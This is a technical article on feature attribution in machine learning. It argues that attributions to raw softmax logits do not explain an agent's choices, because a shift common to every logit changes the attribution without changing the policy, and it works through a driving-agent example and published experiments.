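# Attribution to softmax logits and the explanation of action choices

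## Logits, policies and feature attribution

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes one number that the model produced for one input and divides it among the parts of that input, giving each part a share of the credit or blame. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, where the parts are pixels, and later applied them to agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose an action. People usually apply attribution to an agent to learn why it chose a particular action. How much they learn depends on which number they divide, because an agent with several possible actions computes a score for each and typically converts the scores into probabilities.

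### From logits to a policy

For an agent with a fixed, finite set of actions, the network ends in a layer with one output per action. The output for action a is called its logit, written z_a, and can be any real number. OpenDILab, an open-source project for reinforcement learning (training by reward), publishes example code for PPO, a common training algorithm, that implements this in a few lines. An encoder turns the observation into 32 numbers, and a single linear layer turns those into the logits.

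Logits do not add up to anything in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function converts them:

p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The sum runs over all actions b. Exponentials are positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities add up to one. An action with a higher logit gets a higher probability. McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of course slides, uses the same formula for a simpler learner that faces one choice repeatedly, and calls the scores preferences.

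A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, usually written π(a | s) for action a in state s, as in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020). A softmax policy computes these probabilities from logits. *Action Shaping* (2026), for example, adds a scaled correction to each state's vector of base logits and applies softmax to the sum. Some agents choose actions without computing probabilities. Chen and colleagues study deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward from each action, and the standard version takes the action with the highest estimate.

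### What an attribution divides

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) consider a network that maps an input with N features to C outputs. The user picks one output, c, as the attribution target, and the attribution method returns N numbers, one for each feature's contribution to that output. For an agent, the target could be the logit of the chosen action, the probability of that action, or a combination such as the difference between two logits.

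Feature attribution methods are very often used to explain a logit. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the raw score of one class as the function to explain whenever a model has several classes. The first item on their checklist for authors is nevertheless whether the study attributed a logit, a probability, a loss or some other output. Chen and colleagues describe how people apply the methods to agents, and allow the action's score to be taken either before or after softmax.

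One good reason for preferring the logit comes from work on visualizing what a classifier has learned about a class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images that maximized the class's logit, because the probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of the other classes. Maximizing the probability instead produced less clear images. The logit is therefore a sensible target for picturing a single class, but it is less suited to explaining a choice, which also depends on the other scores.

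The other reason is that a method that passes credit backwards through softmax has almost nothing to pass on when the model is confident. When an action's own logit rises a little, its probability rises at the rate p_a(1 − p_a), which is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.001 when it is 0.999. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents an attribution method for language models that stops at the logits partly for this reason. It also acknowledges the drawback that the method misses parts of the network that work by suppression.

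Measuring a contribution to the chosen target also requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For a network, a reference input called the baseline represents the absence of the cause, and for images it is often a black picture. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input that the model scores near zero.

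Write f for the target, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. An attribution is complete if its contributions add up to the change in the target:

sum of all contributions = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is also called summation to delta and, in game theory, efficiency. It fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. In a small example from Sarpong and Commey, f = x_1 × x_2 at the input (1, 1), the correct division depends on the baseline. Measured from the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets one half under the two methods they try. Measured from (1, 0), where the first feature already has its final value, a complete attribution gives the first feature nothing and the second feature everything.

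Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness clearly desirable when the score matters as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums, "and not just to pick the top label". People seldom repeat this condition. An agent's logits are much closer to the case of picking a label.

### The methods in outline

The method that needs the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which the target changes when one feature changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by the size of this rate. They reasoned from a linear model, where each pixel's weight shows how much it matters, and treated a deep network as roughly linear near the given image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the technique, and describes a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction, though strictly the change would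 be in the score.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments that produce a final capital of 1.05 × x_1 + 10 × x_2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000. The method called gradient times input calculates these contributions by multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature.

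Gradient times input is complete with respect to a baseline of zero for a linear function without a constant term, but not necessarily for a nonlinear function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though x is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

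Their remedy is integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

contribution of feature i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

On the flat-topped function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the contribution is 1, as it should be. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. The method is complete for any function that is smooth enough, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Its inventors also argued that it is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated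 Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the target is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the target when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time, starting with none. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized the idea in machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP treats an absent feature as unknown, so it starts from the model's average prediction. Shapley values are complete, but they need not match integrated gradients. For example, if the target is the smaller of x_1 and x_2, the baseline is (0, 0) and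 the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x_1, whereas Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

A Shapley value also requires a single number as its payoff. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, observe that a model with more than two classes outputs a distribution, and that people typically handle this by calculating Shapley values for each class separately.

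Direct logit attribution divides a logit among parts of the network instead of parts of the input. It relies on the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that every component of a transformer adds a vector to a running total. The model multiplies the final total by a matrix with one column for each word in the vocabulary, which gives one logit per word. Each logit is therefore a sum of the components' shares, and a component's share is its vector multiplied by the column for that word. The model usually rescales the total just before the matrix multiplication, so the split is exact only if one treats the scale as a constant. The share covers only what the component adds to the logit directly, not its influence on later components.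 The same arithmetic applies to an agent if the columns stand for actions instead of words.

### A driving agent

The following sections use one example, small enough to check by hand. A driving agent can brake, swerve or continue. It detects three features: an obstacle ahead, a wet road and daylight. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each action's logit is a weighted sum of the features with no constant term. All three features are present in the scene to be explained and absent in the baseline. Every logit in the baseline is therefore 0, and every action has a probability of one third.

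| | Brake | Swerve | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Wet road | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Daylight | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Logit** | **6** | **4** | **2** |
| **Probability** | **0.867** | **0.117** | **0.016** |

The top three rows show the contributions. The obstacle raises the logits for braking and swerving equally and lowers the logit for continuing. The wet road raises the logit for braking and lowers the logit for swerving. Adding up each column gives the logits. Their exponentials are exp(6) ≈ 403.4, exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(2) ≈ 7.4, which sum to 465.4. The action with the largest logit therefore has a probability of 403.4 / 465.4 ≈ 0.867.

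Because the policy is linear, several attribution methods give the same result here. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and several related methods coincide on a linear model. Shapley values also match, because each feature changes the logit by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. The plain gradient gives the same numbers too, because every feature here has the value 1. The attribution is complete: for Brake, 2 + 1 + 3 equals the rise in the logit from 0 to 6. The result still depends on the baseline and the target. If the reference scene were already in daylight, daylight would contribute nothing to any logit. If the target were the probability of braking, the attribution would divide up a rise of 0.533 instead of 6.

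Suppose that an engineer wants to know why the car braked and, following common practice, attributes the logit for Brake. Every method described above ranks daylight first with 3, followed by the obstacle with 2 and the wet road with 1, so daylight accounts for half of the logit. The arithmetic is correct, but daylight also adds 3 to Swerve and to Continue, so it favours no action over another. According to the McGill slides, one could add 1000 to every preference without changing the probabilities. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) raises the same difficulty for image classifiers, where the value of one logit alone does not determine the prediction.

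## Why attributions to a single logit are not unique

Daylight makes up half of the logit for braking but does not affect whether the car brakes. This happens because every softmax policy corresponds to infinitely many sets of logits, and an attribution to a single logit depends on which set is used.

### Equal probabilities mean a common shift

Two lists of logits, z and w, give the same probabilities if and only if they differ by the same amount for every action. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents select tools, includes a proof of both directions.

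Suppose first that w_a = z_a + c for every action a. Then

exp(w_a) / Σ_b exp(w_b) = exp(c) exp(z_a) / (exp(c) Σ_b exp(z_b)) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The factor exp(c) cancels, so the probabilities are equal.

Now suppose instead that the probabilities are equal, and write S_z and S_w for the two sums of exponentials. For every action a, exp(w_a) / S_w = exp(z_a) / S_z. Multiplying by S_w and taking logarithms gives

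w_a = z_a + log(S_w / S_z)

The last term does not depend on a, so the logits can differ only by a common shift.

This proof concerns one input. An agent meets many inputs, and the shift at one of them places no constraint on the shift at another. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, go through the same steps for whole networks and arrive at a shift that depends on the input but not on the class. Two agents therefore have the same policy exactly when their logits are related by

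z̃_a(x) = z_a(x) + g(x)

where g can be any function of the input. It could be a constant, the brightness of one pixel or the output of another neural network.

Such a shift is easy to build. The last layer of a typical network multiplies the final hidden state (the list of numbers that the earlier layers computed) by one weight vector per action. Lee and Kondor point out that adding the same vector to all of these weight vectors adds the same amount to every logit. That amount is linear in the hidden state. For any other g, an engineer can add a unit that computes g and connect it to every logit with a weight of 1.

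### What the shift does to an attribution

Most of the methods outlined earlier are linear in the target: the attribution of a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues include this property among the axioms that integrated gradients satisfy. If A is any linear attribution rule, then for every action a

A(z_a + g) = A(z_a) + A(g)

Adding the same function g(x) to every action's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds the attribution of g to each logit's attribution. With the plain gradient, this addition is the gradient of g. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, it is a set of contributions that sum to g(x) − g(x′), the change in g between the baseline x′ and the input x. In direct logit attribution, if the shift comes from a vector added to every action's column of the unembedding matrix, each component's contribution changes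 by the dot product of that vector and the component's output vector.

Suppose that an engineer modifies the driving agent by adding 5 to every logit when the road is wet and subtracting 3 from every logit in daylight. The contributions become:

| | Brake | Swerve | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Wet road | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Daylight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | **8** | **6** | **4** |
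| **Probability** | **0.867** | **0.117** | **0.016** |

The probabilities are unchanged in this scene and in the seven other combinations of the three features. But the attribution for Brake has changed from (obstacle 2, wet road 1, daylight 3) to (obstacle 2, wet road 6, daylight 0), which reverses the ranking of the features. The wet road's contribution to the logit for swerving has also changed sign, from −1 to +4.

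The engineer can give Brake any attribution (t_1, t_2, t_3) by increasing feature i's weight for every action by t_i minus the feature's old contribution to Brake's logit. Completeness doesn't prevent this, since it constrains only the total. For example, if the engineer adds 2 to the original weights for a wet road and subtracts 2 from those for daylight, the changes cancel in this scene. The logits keep their original values of 6, 4 and 2, and are still 0 at the baseline, but the attribution for Brake becomes (2, 3, 1), which again puts the wet road first and daylight last.

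Adding the same shift to every logit cannot change the gap between actions. In all three versions of the agent, the wet road contributes 2 more to the Brake logit than to the Swerve logit.

### Gradients and heat maps in image classifiers

Researchers have known a special case of this problem for a decade. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which presents an attribution method called DeepLIFT, notes that an input that contributes equally to every class effectively contributes nothing once softmax has been applied. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew the wider conclusion. They compared the gradient of a logit with the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, the gradient is

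∇loss_i = −∇z_i + Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

Adding g to every logit subtracts ∇g in the first term of the loss gradient and adds it back in the second, because the probabilities sum to one. The loss and its gradient stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" for understanding how a classifier tells classes apart, and they advise against explanations based on them. The practice has continued despite this advice, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still describes logit gradients as the more common choice in the literature on explanation.

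If the gradient of a logit could be anything, it is odd that in ordinary networks it so often highlights the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret try to explain this through what the logits imply about the distribution of the images.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed that a small change to a real network is enough to exploit the ambiguity. They used VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and explained its outputs with Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights each feature map of a late layer by the average gradient of the target with respect to that map, then sums the weighted maps into a heat map. They summed the activations across all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by K = 10, and added the result to every logit.

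The modified network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for every image. In Lerma and Lucas's examples, however, Grad-CAM applied to a logit now highlights the top-left corner, whether the class is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Grad-CAM applied to the probabilities gives the same maps as before. The attack requires no retraining or tampering with the images, so anyone who can upload a model to a public repository could carry it out, and comparing outputs would not reveal it.

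A misplaced heat map often indicates a flaw in the model. For example, if a classifier recognizes horses by a watermark that happens to appear in the horse pictures, a good attribution method should highlight the watermark. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect. Lerma and Lucas stress that their case is different, because the modified VGG19 does not rely on the corner to tell classes apart any more than the original did.

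*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes the same weakness in class activation mapping, the simpler method from which Grad-CAM developed. Adding a constant to one feature's weight for every class brightens the heat map wherever that feature is active. Subtracting a large enough constant makes positive contributions negative, and because many implementations discard negative values, a region can vanish from the map.

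HiResCAM is a variant whose values add up exactly to the logit. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* proves that adding the same matrix to every class's HiResCAM map never changes the prediction, whatever the matrix. The maps are therefore more ambiguous than the logits, with one undetermined number per location instead of one per image.

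### Why training does not settle the matter

Lerma and Lucas show that training does not remove a useless common term. The loss depends only on the probabilities, which the added term does not affect, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the term is zero. Further training therefore changes the remaining weights exactly as it would have in the original network. Training both versions from scratch with the same initial weights would also produce the same final weights and leave the extra connection in place.

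The problem can also arise without sabotage. In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas argue that two ordinary training runs could produce classifiers that behave alike near a given input but have very different logit gradients. Feature 1 could look far more important than feature 2 in one classifier and far less important in the other, even though neither feature affects the probabilities.

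This could happen because, in their formulas, the loss changes with each logit at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus the target probability. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so these rates sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weight vectors then cancel when summed over classes, so the average weight vector keeps the random value it had before training. Part of what all the logits share is therefore left over from initialization. A penalty on large weights, which many training procedures include, would shrink this remnant even though it does not harm the predictions.

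### From non-uniqueness to explanation

The mathematics shows that logit attributions can differ between agents that behave identically. To conclude that they fail to explain behaviour, one also needs a claim about explanation. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a choice should be the same for two agents with the same policy.
2. Attributions to a raw logit can differ between two such agents.
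3. Therefore, attributions to a raw logit do not explain the choice.

The driving agent and its modified version establish step 2. The dispute is about step 1.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reviews how the field judges whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. One working assumption it reports is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions. The paper leaves the merits of the assumption for later discussion.

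According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), someone who has seen a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. The driving agent's logit attribution fails this test. An observer who learns that daylight accounts for half of the logit for Brake would expect the car to behave differently at night, but removing daylight leaves the probability of braking unchanged at 0.867. Removing the obstacle lowers it to 0.665, and removing the wet road lowers it to 0.488, because braking then has no advantage over swerving. The modified agent's attribution of (2, 6, 0) ranks the features by the size of these effects, but only because of the shift that the engineer picked. Adding 10 to every logit in daylight would make daylight's attribution the largest again.

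The main objection is that an explanation may concern how an agent works as well as what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a related point about models used in science. A model can track a phenomenon perfectly even if its structure differs from the phenomenon's, so an accurate explanation of the model could still mislead a scientist about the phenomenon.

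By this standard, the two versions of VGG19 are different mechanisms. Only the modified version has a connection from the corner to every logit, and an account of how it works would be incomplete without that connection. Step 1 is therefore too strong as it stands, because two agents with the same policy can need different explanations of how they work.

This does not make the logit attribution an explanation of the choice, however. The mechanism that produces the choice includes softmax, which cancels whatever the connection adds. A full account of the mechanism would include both the connection and the cancellation, but an attribution to one logit leaves out the cancellation. The argument needs only a weaker version of step 1, which is that a part of the mechanism that cannot affect the policy should not count as a reason for the choice. Logit attributions break this rule whenever they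 credit something like daylight. They can still accurately describe how a network computes one of its logits.

Standard training compares probabilities with target probabilities, and even the common loss function that takes logits as its input applies softmax internally. A network whose intended outputs were logits would need target values for the logits. Lerma and Lucas observe that training therefore does not fit the view, which might be used to defend logit attributions, that the logits are the real output and the probabilities are just a convenient way to display them.

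Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to refute explanation methods by counterexample, since every explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is in practice. Their objection is a fair warning against concluding too much from a doctored VGG19. If the shared part of an agent's logits barely changes with the input, the attribution to one logit may be a good approximation. But that depends on the agent, and the attribution doesn't show how large the shared part is.

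### Why implementation invariance does not help

Integrated gradients are not exempt, although Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy an axiom called implementation invariance. The axiom requires that two networks receive identical attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different they are inside. Integrated gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the gradients of the function the network computes.

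Whether the axiom requires the two agents to receive the same attribution depends on whether the target is a logit or a probability. For a logit, the axiom covers only networks that produce the same value of that logit as each other on every input. The original driving agent has a logit of 6 for Brake and the modified one has a logit of 8, so they compute different functions and the axiom permits different attributions. Their probabilities are the same, so they must receive the same attribution when the target is a probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define the method for a function whose values lie between 0 and 1, which fits a probability but not a logit. In their translation example, they attribute the probability of each output word.

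Lerma and Lucas claim that integrated gradients lose their model-agnostic property when applied to scores before softmax. Strictly speaking, the method still gives the same attributions for any two implementations of the same logit, but it can give different ones for networks that have the same probabilities. The original case for the axiom nevertheless supports their concern. Sundararajan and colleagues worried that a network with more degrees of freedom than it needs could end up with either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on how training began, and they thought it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason. A shift common to all the logits is a surplus degree of freedom of this kind.

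### Baselines, shifted inputs and ripples

Three other problems also make attributions unstable, and solving one of them does not solve the common shift.

A common shift makes attributions differ between two agents even when the baseline is the same, so its effect is separate from that of the choice of baseline, which changes the attribution for a single agent. Even with a reference scene in daylight, the wet road still contributes 1 to the logit for Brake in the original driving agent and 6 in the modified one. The shift equally affects the plain gradient, which uses no baseline.

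A shift of the inputs is easy to confuse with a shift of the logits. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, adjusting the constant terms in its first layer to compensate. After that adjustment, the two networks compute the same values, including the logits. The plain gradients were also identical, but gradient times input gave different heat maps. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was a vector of zeros but stayed the same when it was a black image, because black is 0 in the original data and -1 in the shifted data. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead, integrated gradients changed for every baseline they tried.

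The driving agent shows the same effect. Suppose the engineer codes each feature as 0 when present and −1 when absent, and adjusts the constant terms so that every logit stays the same. Gradient times input then gives each of the three features a contribution of zero, because each now has the value 0, although the gradients are still 2, 1 and 3. A common shift instead changes the gradients of the logits and leaves the inputs alone. Taking the probability as the target removes the effect of a common shift, but gradient times input would still depend on how the engineer codes the features.

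The last problem affects the gradient of the loss, which a common shift does not change. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding ε sin(mx) to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the gradient by as much as mε for each feature. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient for each feature can change by as much as 10. Gradients of probabilities can have the same problem.

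Ripples change the model's behaviour slightly, whereas common shifts do not change it at all. Ripples also largely disappear when a method averages over a path. For a function of one feature, completeness implies that such a ripple can change the integrated gradient by at most 2ε, while a common shift changes it by g(x) − g(x′), which can be arbitrarily large.

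## What the part shared by all logits can mean

Although an engineer can add a shared component to the logits at will, the one in an ordinary trained network comes from the same training as the rest of the network. It could therefore well be informative, and an attribution that includes it could reflect something real. This is the most serious objection to setting the shared component aside. Whether the objection holds depends on what training does to that component, and on whether the logits represent something beyond the choice itself, such as how common the input is or how good the situation is.

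### What training does to it

If a loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, a common shift leaves it unchanged, so its derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero:

Σ_a ∂L/∂z_a = 0

The previous section used this fact for cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss. Each derivative is p_a − y_a, where y_a is 1 for the correct action and 0 for the others. If braking is correct in the driving scene, the derivatives are −0.133 for Brake, 0.117 for Swerve and 0.016 for Continue. The same fact holds for basic policy-gradient methods, which train an agent by raising the log-probability of actions that turned out well.

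Suppose that the last layer computes z_a = w_a · h, where h is the hidden state, and that it shares no weights with the rest of the network. The gradient for w_a is (p_a − y_a)h, and these gradients also sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the average weight vector

w̄ = (1/K) Σ_a w_a, for K actions,

never leaves its initial value. In the driving agent, one step with a learning rate of 1 changes the three daylight weights from 3, 3 and 3 to 3.133, 2.883 and 2.984, which still average 3. If all the weights had started at zero, this kind of training could never have given daylight a weight of 3 for every action.

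The average logit is w̄ · h. Training shapes h, but w̄ has no effect on how, because the gradient with respect to h is Σ_a (p_a − y_a)w_a, where w̄ also cancels. The average logit is therefore a random combination of learned features. This may help explain why heat maps for raw logits look sensible, because features that respond to objects are active where the objects are, even when the weights that combine them are arbitrary.

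The size of this remnant depends on the number of actions, K. If the initial weight vectors are independent and centred on zero, their average is about 1/√K times as long as a single one. That is 3% for a classifier with 1,000 classes but 58% for an agent with three actions, so the problem starts out larger in agents with few actions than in the image classifiers for which researchers developed most attribution methods.

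Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks this remnant by multiplying every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses a factor of 1 − 0.0001. That factor would shrink w̄ to about 0.005% of its initial length over 100,000 steps of plain gradient descent.

### Optimisers, rounding and z-loss

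Most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser, which breaks the cancellation. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. A language model's last layer has one vector per word, and the scale of this average differs from word to word. The rescaled updates therefore don't sum to zero, even though the gradients still do, and the vectors drift in a common direction. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the drift to this and proposes a version of Adam that uses the same running average for every word, so that the updates sum to zero again.

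Under Adam, the shared component therefore depends on the training data, even though it does not reduce the loss. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained language models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. At the higher rates, the average logit of the unmodified models diverged, and weight decay helped only slightly. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector after each training step kept the average logit at zero without changing the probabilities or the loss.

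Many language models also tie their embeddings, using the same vector to read a word as input and to score it as output. Each vector then receives a second gradient from its role as an input, and these second gradients need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and colleagues got quite similar results with and without tying. Tying is relevant to agents that act by writing text, but not to one like the driving agent, whose actions are not among its inputs.

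Rounding can also move the average. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that keep training, without weight decay, long after they classify every training example correctly. Once the correct logit leads the others by more than about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its gradient to exactly zero while the other gradients stay slightly positive, so the sum of all the gradients is positive. This pushes w̄ away from the average hidden state, which then drifts away from w̄, and under the paper's assumptions both grow exponentially. Even the correct logits can end up far below zero, so an attribution to a raw logit in such a network would mostly describe the effect of rounding error. The growth also sets off sudden jumps in the loss. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic stopped these jumps.

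Fine-tuning can change the shared component while leaving the rest almost untouched. In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters by mixing its logits with those of an earlier, weaker version. Across 200 examples, the average logit fell by 66%, from 2.87 to 0.97, while the overall size of the logits' deviations from their average fell by 0.8%. They argue that such drift occurs because noise and weight decay can shift the average and cross-entropy does not correct the shift. This evidence comes from a single run with an unusual method.

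One common addition to the loss does push back. Write Z for the denominator of softmax, Σ_a exp(z_a). The z-loss adds the penalty

λ (log Z)², typically with λ = 0.0001

Adding c to every logit raises log Z by c, so with the penalty the total loss depends on the shift, and training pulls log Z towards zero. Since log p_a = z_a − log Z, the logits equal the log-probabilities when log Z = 0. In the driving scene, log Z is log 465.4 ≈ 6.14. If it were zero, with the same probabilities, the logits would be −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. If log Z were zero in every scene, daylight would contribute nothing to any logit.

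Several language models, including OLMo 2 and Chameleon, were trained with z-loss to keep training stable. Very large logits can cause rounding errors. In an example that Stollenwerk and colleagues take from earlier work, one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, which gives the first a probability of 0.142. If the computer rounds 128.5 to 128, the probability drops to 0.091. Adding the same amount to every logit is harmless in exact arithmetic, but it can change the choice if the amount is large enough to reduce precision. It can also matter in models such as Gemma 2, which squash each logit into a fixed range before softmax, if it happens before the squashing.

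Z-loss has the useful side effect for attribution of replacing an arbitrary shared component with one that the probabilities determine, though only approximately, because the penalty is weak. In the experiments by Stollenwerk and colleagues, z-loss kept the average logit negative, as expected, since the average of K log-probabilities cannot exceed −log K, which is −10.8 for their vocabulary of 50,304 words.

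### Logits as log-densities of the input

A classifier's logits can also describe the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret define a joint probability density for an input x and a class a:

p(x, a) = exp(z_a(x)) / C

Here C is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. Bayes' rule then gives the usual softmax formula for the probability of a class given the input, so this definition is consistent with the classifier's predictions. Summing over the classes gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = Z(x) / C. Grathwohl and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 and described an ordinary classifier as an energy-based model. Such a model gives every input a number called its energy, which is low for probable inputs. Here the energy is −log Z(x).

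On this reading, adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the density of x by exp(g(x)), up to the normalizing constant, and does not change the class probabilities. Daylight's contribution of 3 to every logit would mean that the driving agent assigns a daylight scene exp(3) ≈ 20 times the density of the same scene at night. The modified agent from the previous section, whose daylight weights are zero, would assign the two scenes equal density, even though it brakes just as often as the original.

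Standard training doesn't push a network to get these densities right, because the loss never compares them with how often inputs occur. Srinivas and Fleuret still suspected that networks learn them to some degree, and that this is why logit gradients tend to highlight the object in an image. They tested this idea with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

They trained a standard network and three others. The first used score matching, which brings the gradient of the model's log-density closer to the gradient of the data's log-density. The second used a penalty on large logit gradients. The third reversed the main term of score matching to make the density model worse. They then generated images from each network by starting with random inputs and using gradient ascent to increase one class's logit, and asked an independently trained classifier to identify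 the class. The GAN-test score is the share of images that this classifier identified correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested the gradients as explanations. They replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant with the image's average colour. If the ranking is good, the classifier should remain accurate. The networks with score matching and the gradient penalty did best, and the one with anti-score-matching did worst. Because the best two networks might tolerate damaged images better, they repeated the test using all four sets of gradients to explain the same standard network. The results came out in the same order, and the gradients from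 the two better density models explained the standard network better than its own gradients did.

These results support a link between density and good-looking gradients, but they are a problem for using logit gradients to explain a choice. If another network's gradients work better than the network's own, the test probably gives higher scores to maps that show where the object is, whichever network they come from. The density interpretation of the standard network is also weak, because that network gave images with added noise a higher density than real ones. The gradient penalty, which does not target density, beat score matching on the GAN-test, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not say why. The experiments also concern the density of images within a class, which combines the shared component with the part that distinguishes the classes, so they do not isolate the shared component.

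*What do your logits know?* (2026) examines what information logits contain. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues showed three vision-language models artificial scenes of three to ten objects and asked whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear classifiers (probes) to recover facts about the scene from the logits of the first word of the answer. With the 30 to 40 highest logits, the probes identified the object's colour 60% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, against 12% by chance. The probes could also recover properties that the question had not mentioned, such as size, and to some extent the number of other objects.

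Logits can therefore carry much information that is irrelevant to the answer. But 30 logits contain 29 independent differences as well as a shared part, and a probe can use all of them. The result for the top two logits, "Yes" and "No", is better evidence about the shared part. Together, these two logits contain the same information as their difference and their average, yet the probes found the colour only 14% of the time. Their average thus held almost nothing about colour that a linear probe could find. As Fedzechkina and colleagues stress, a probe shows that information is available, not that the model uses it.

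### Logits as action values

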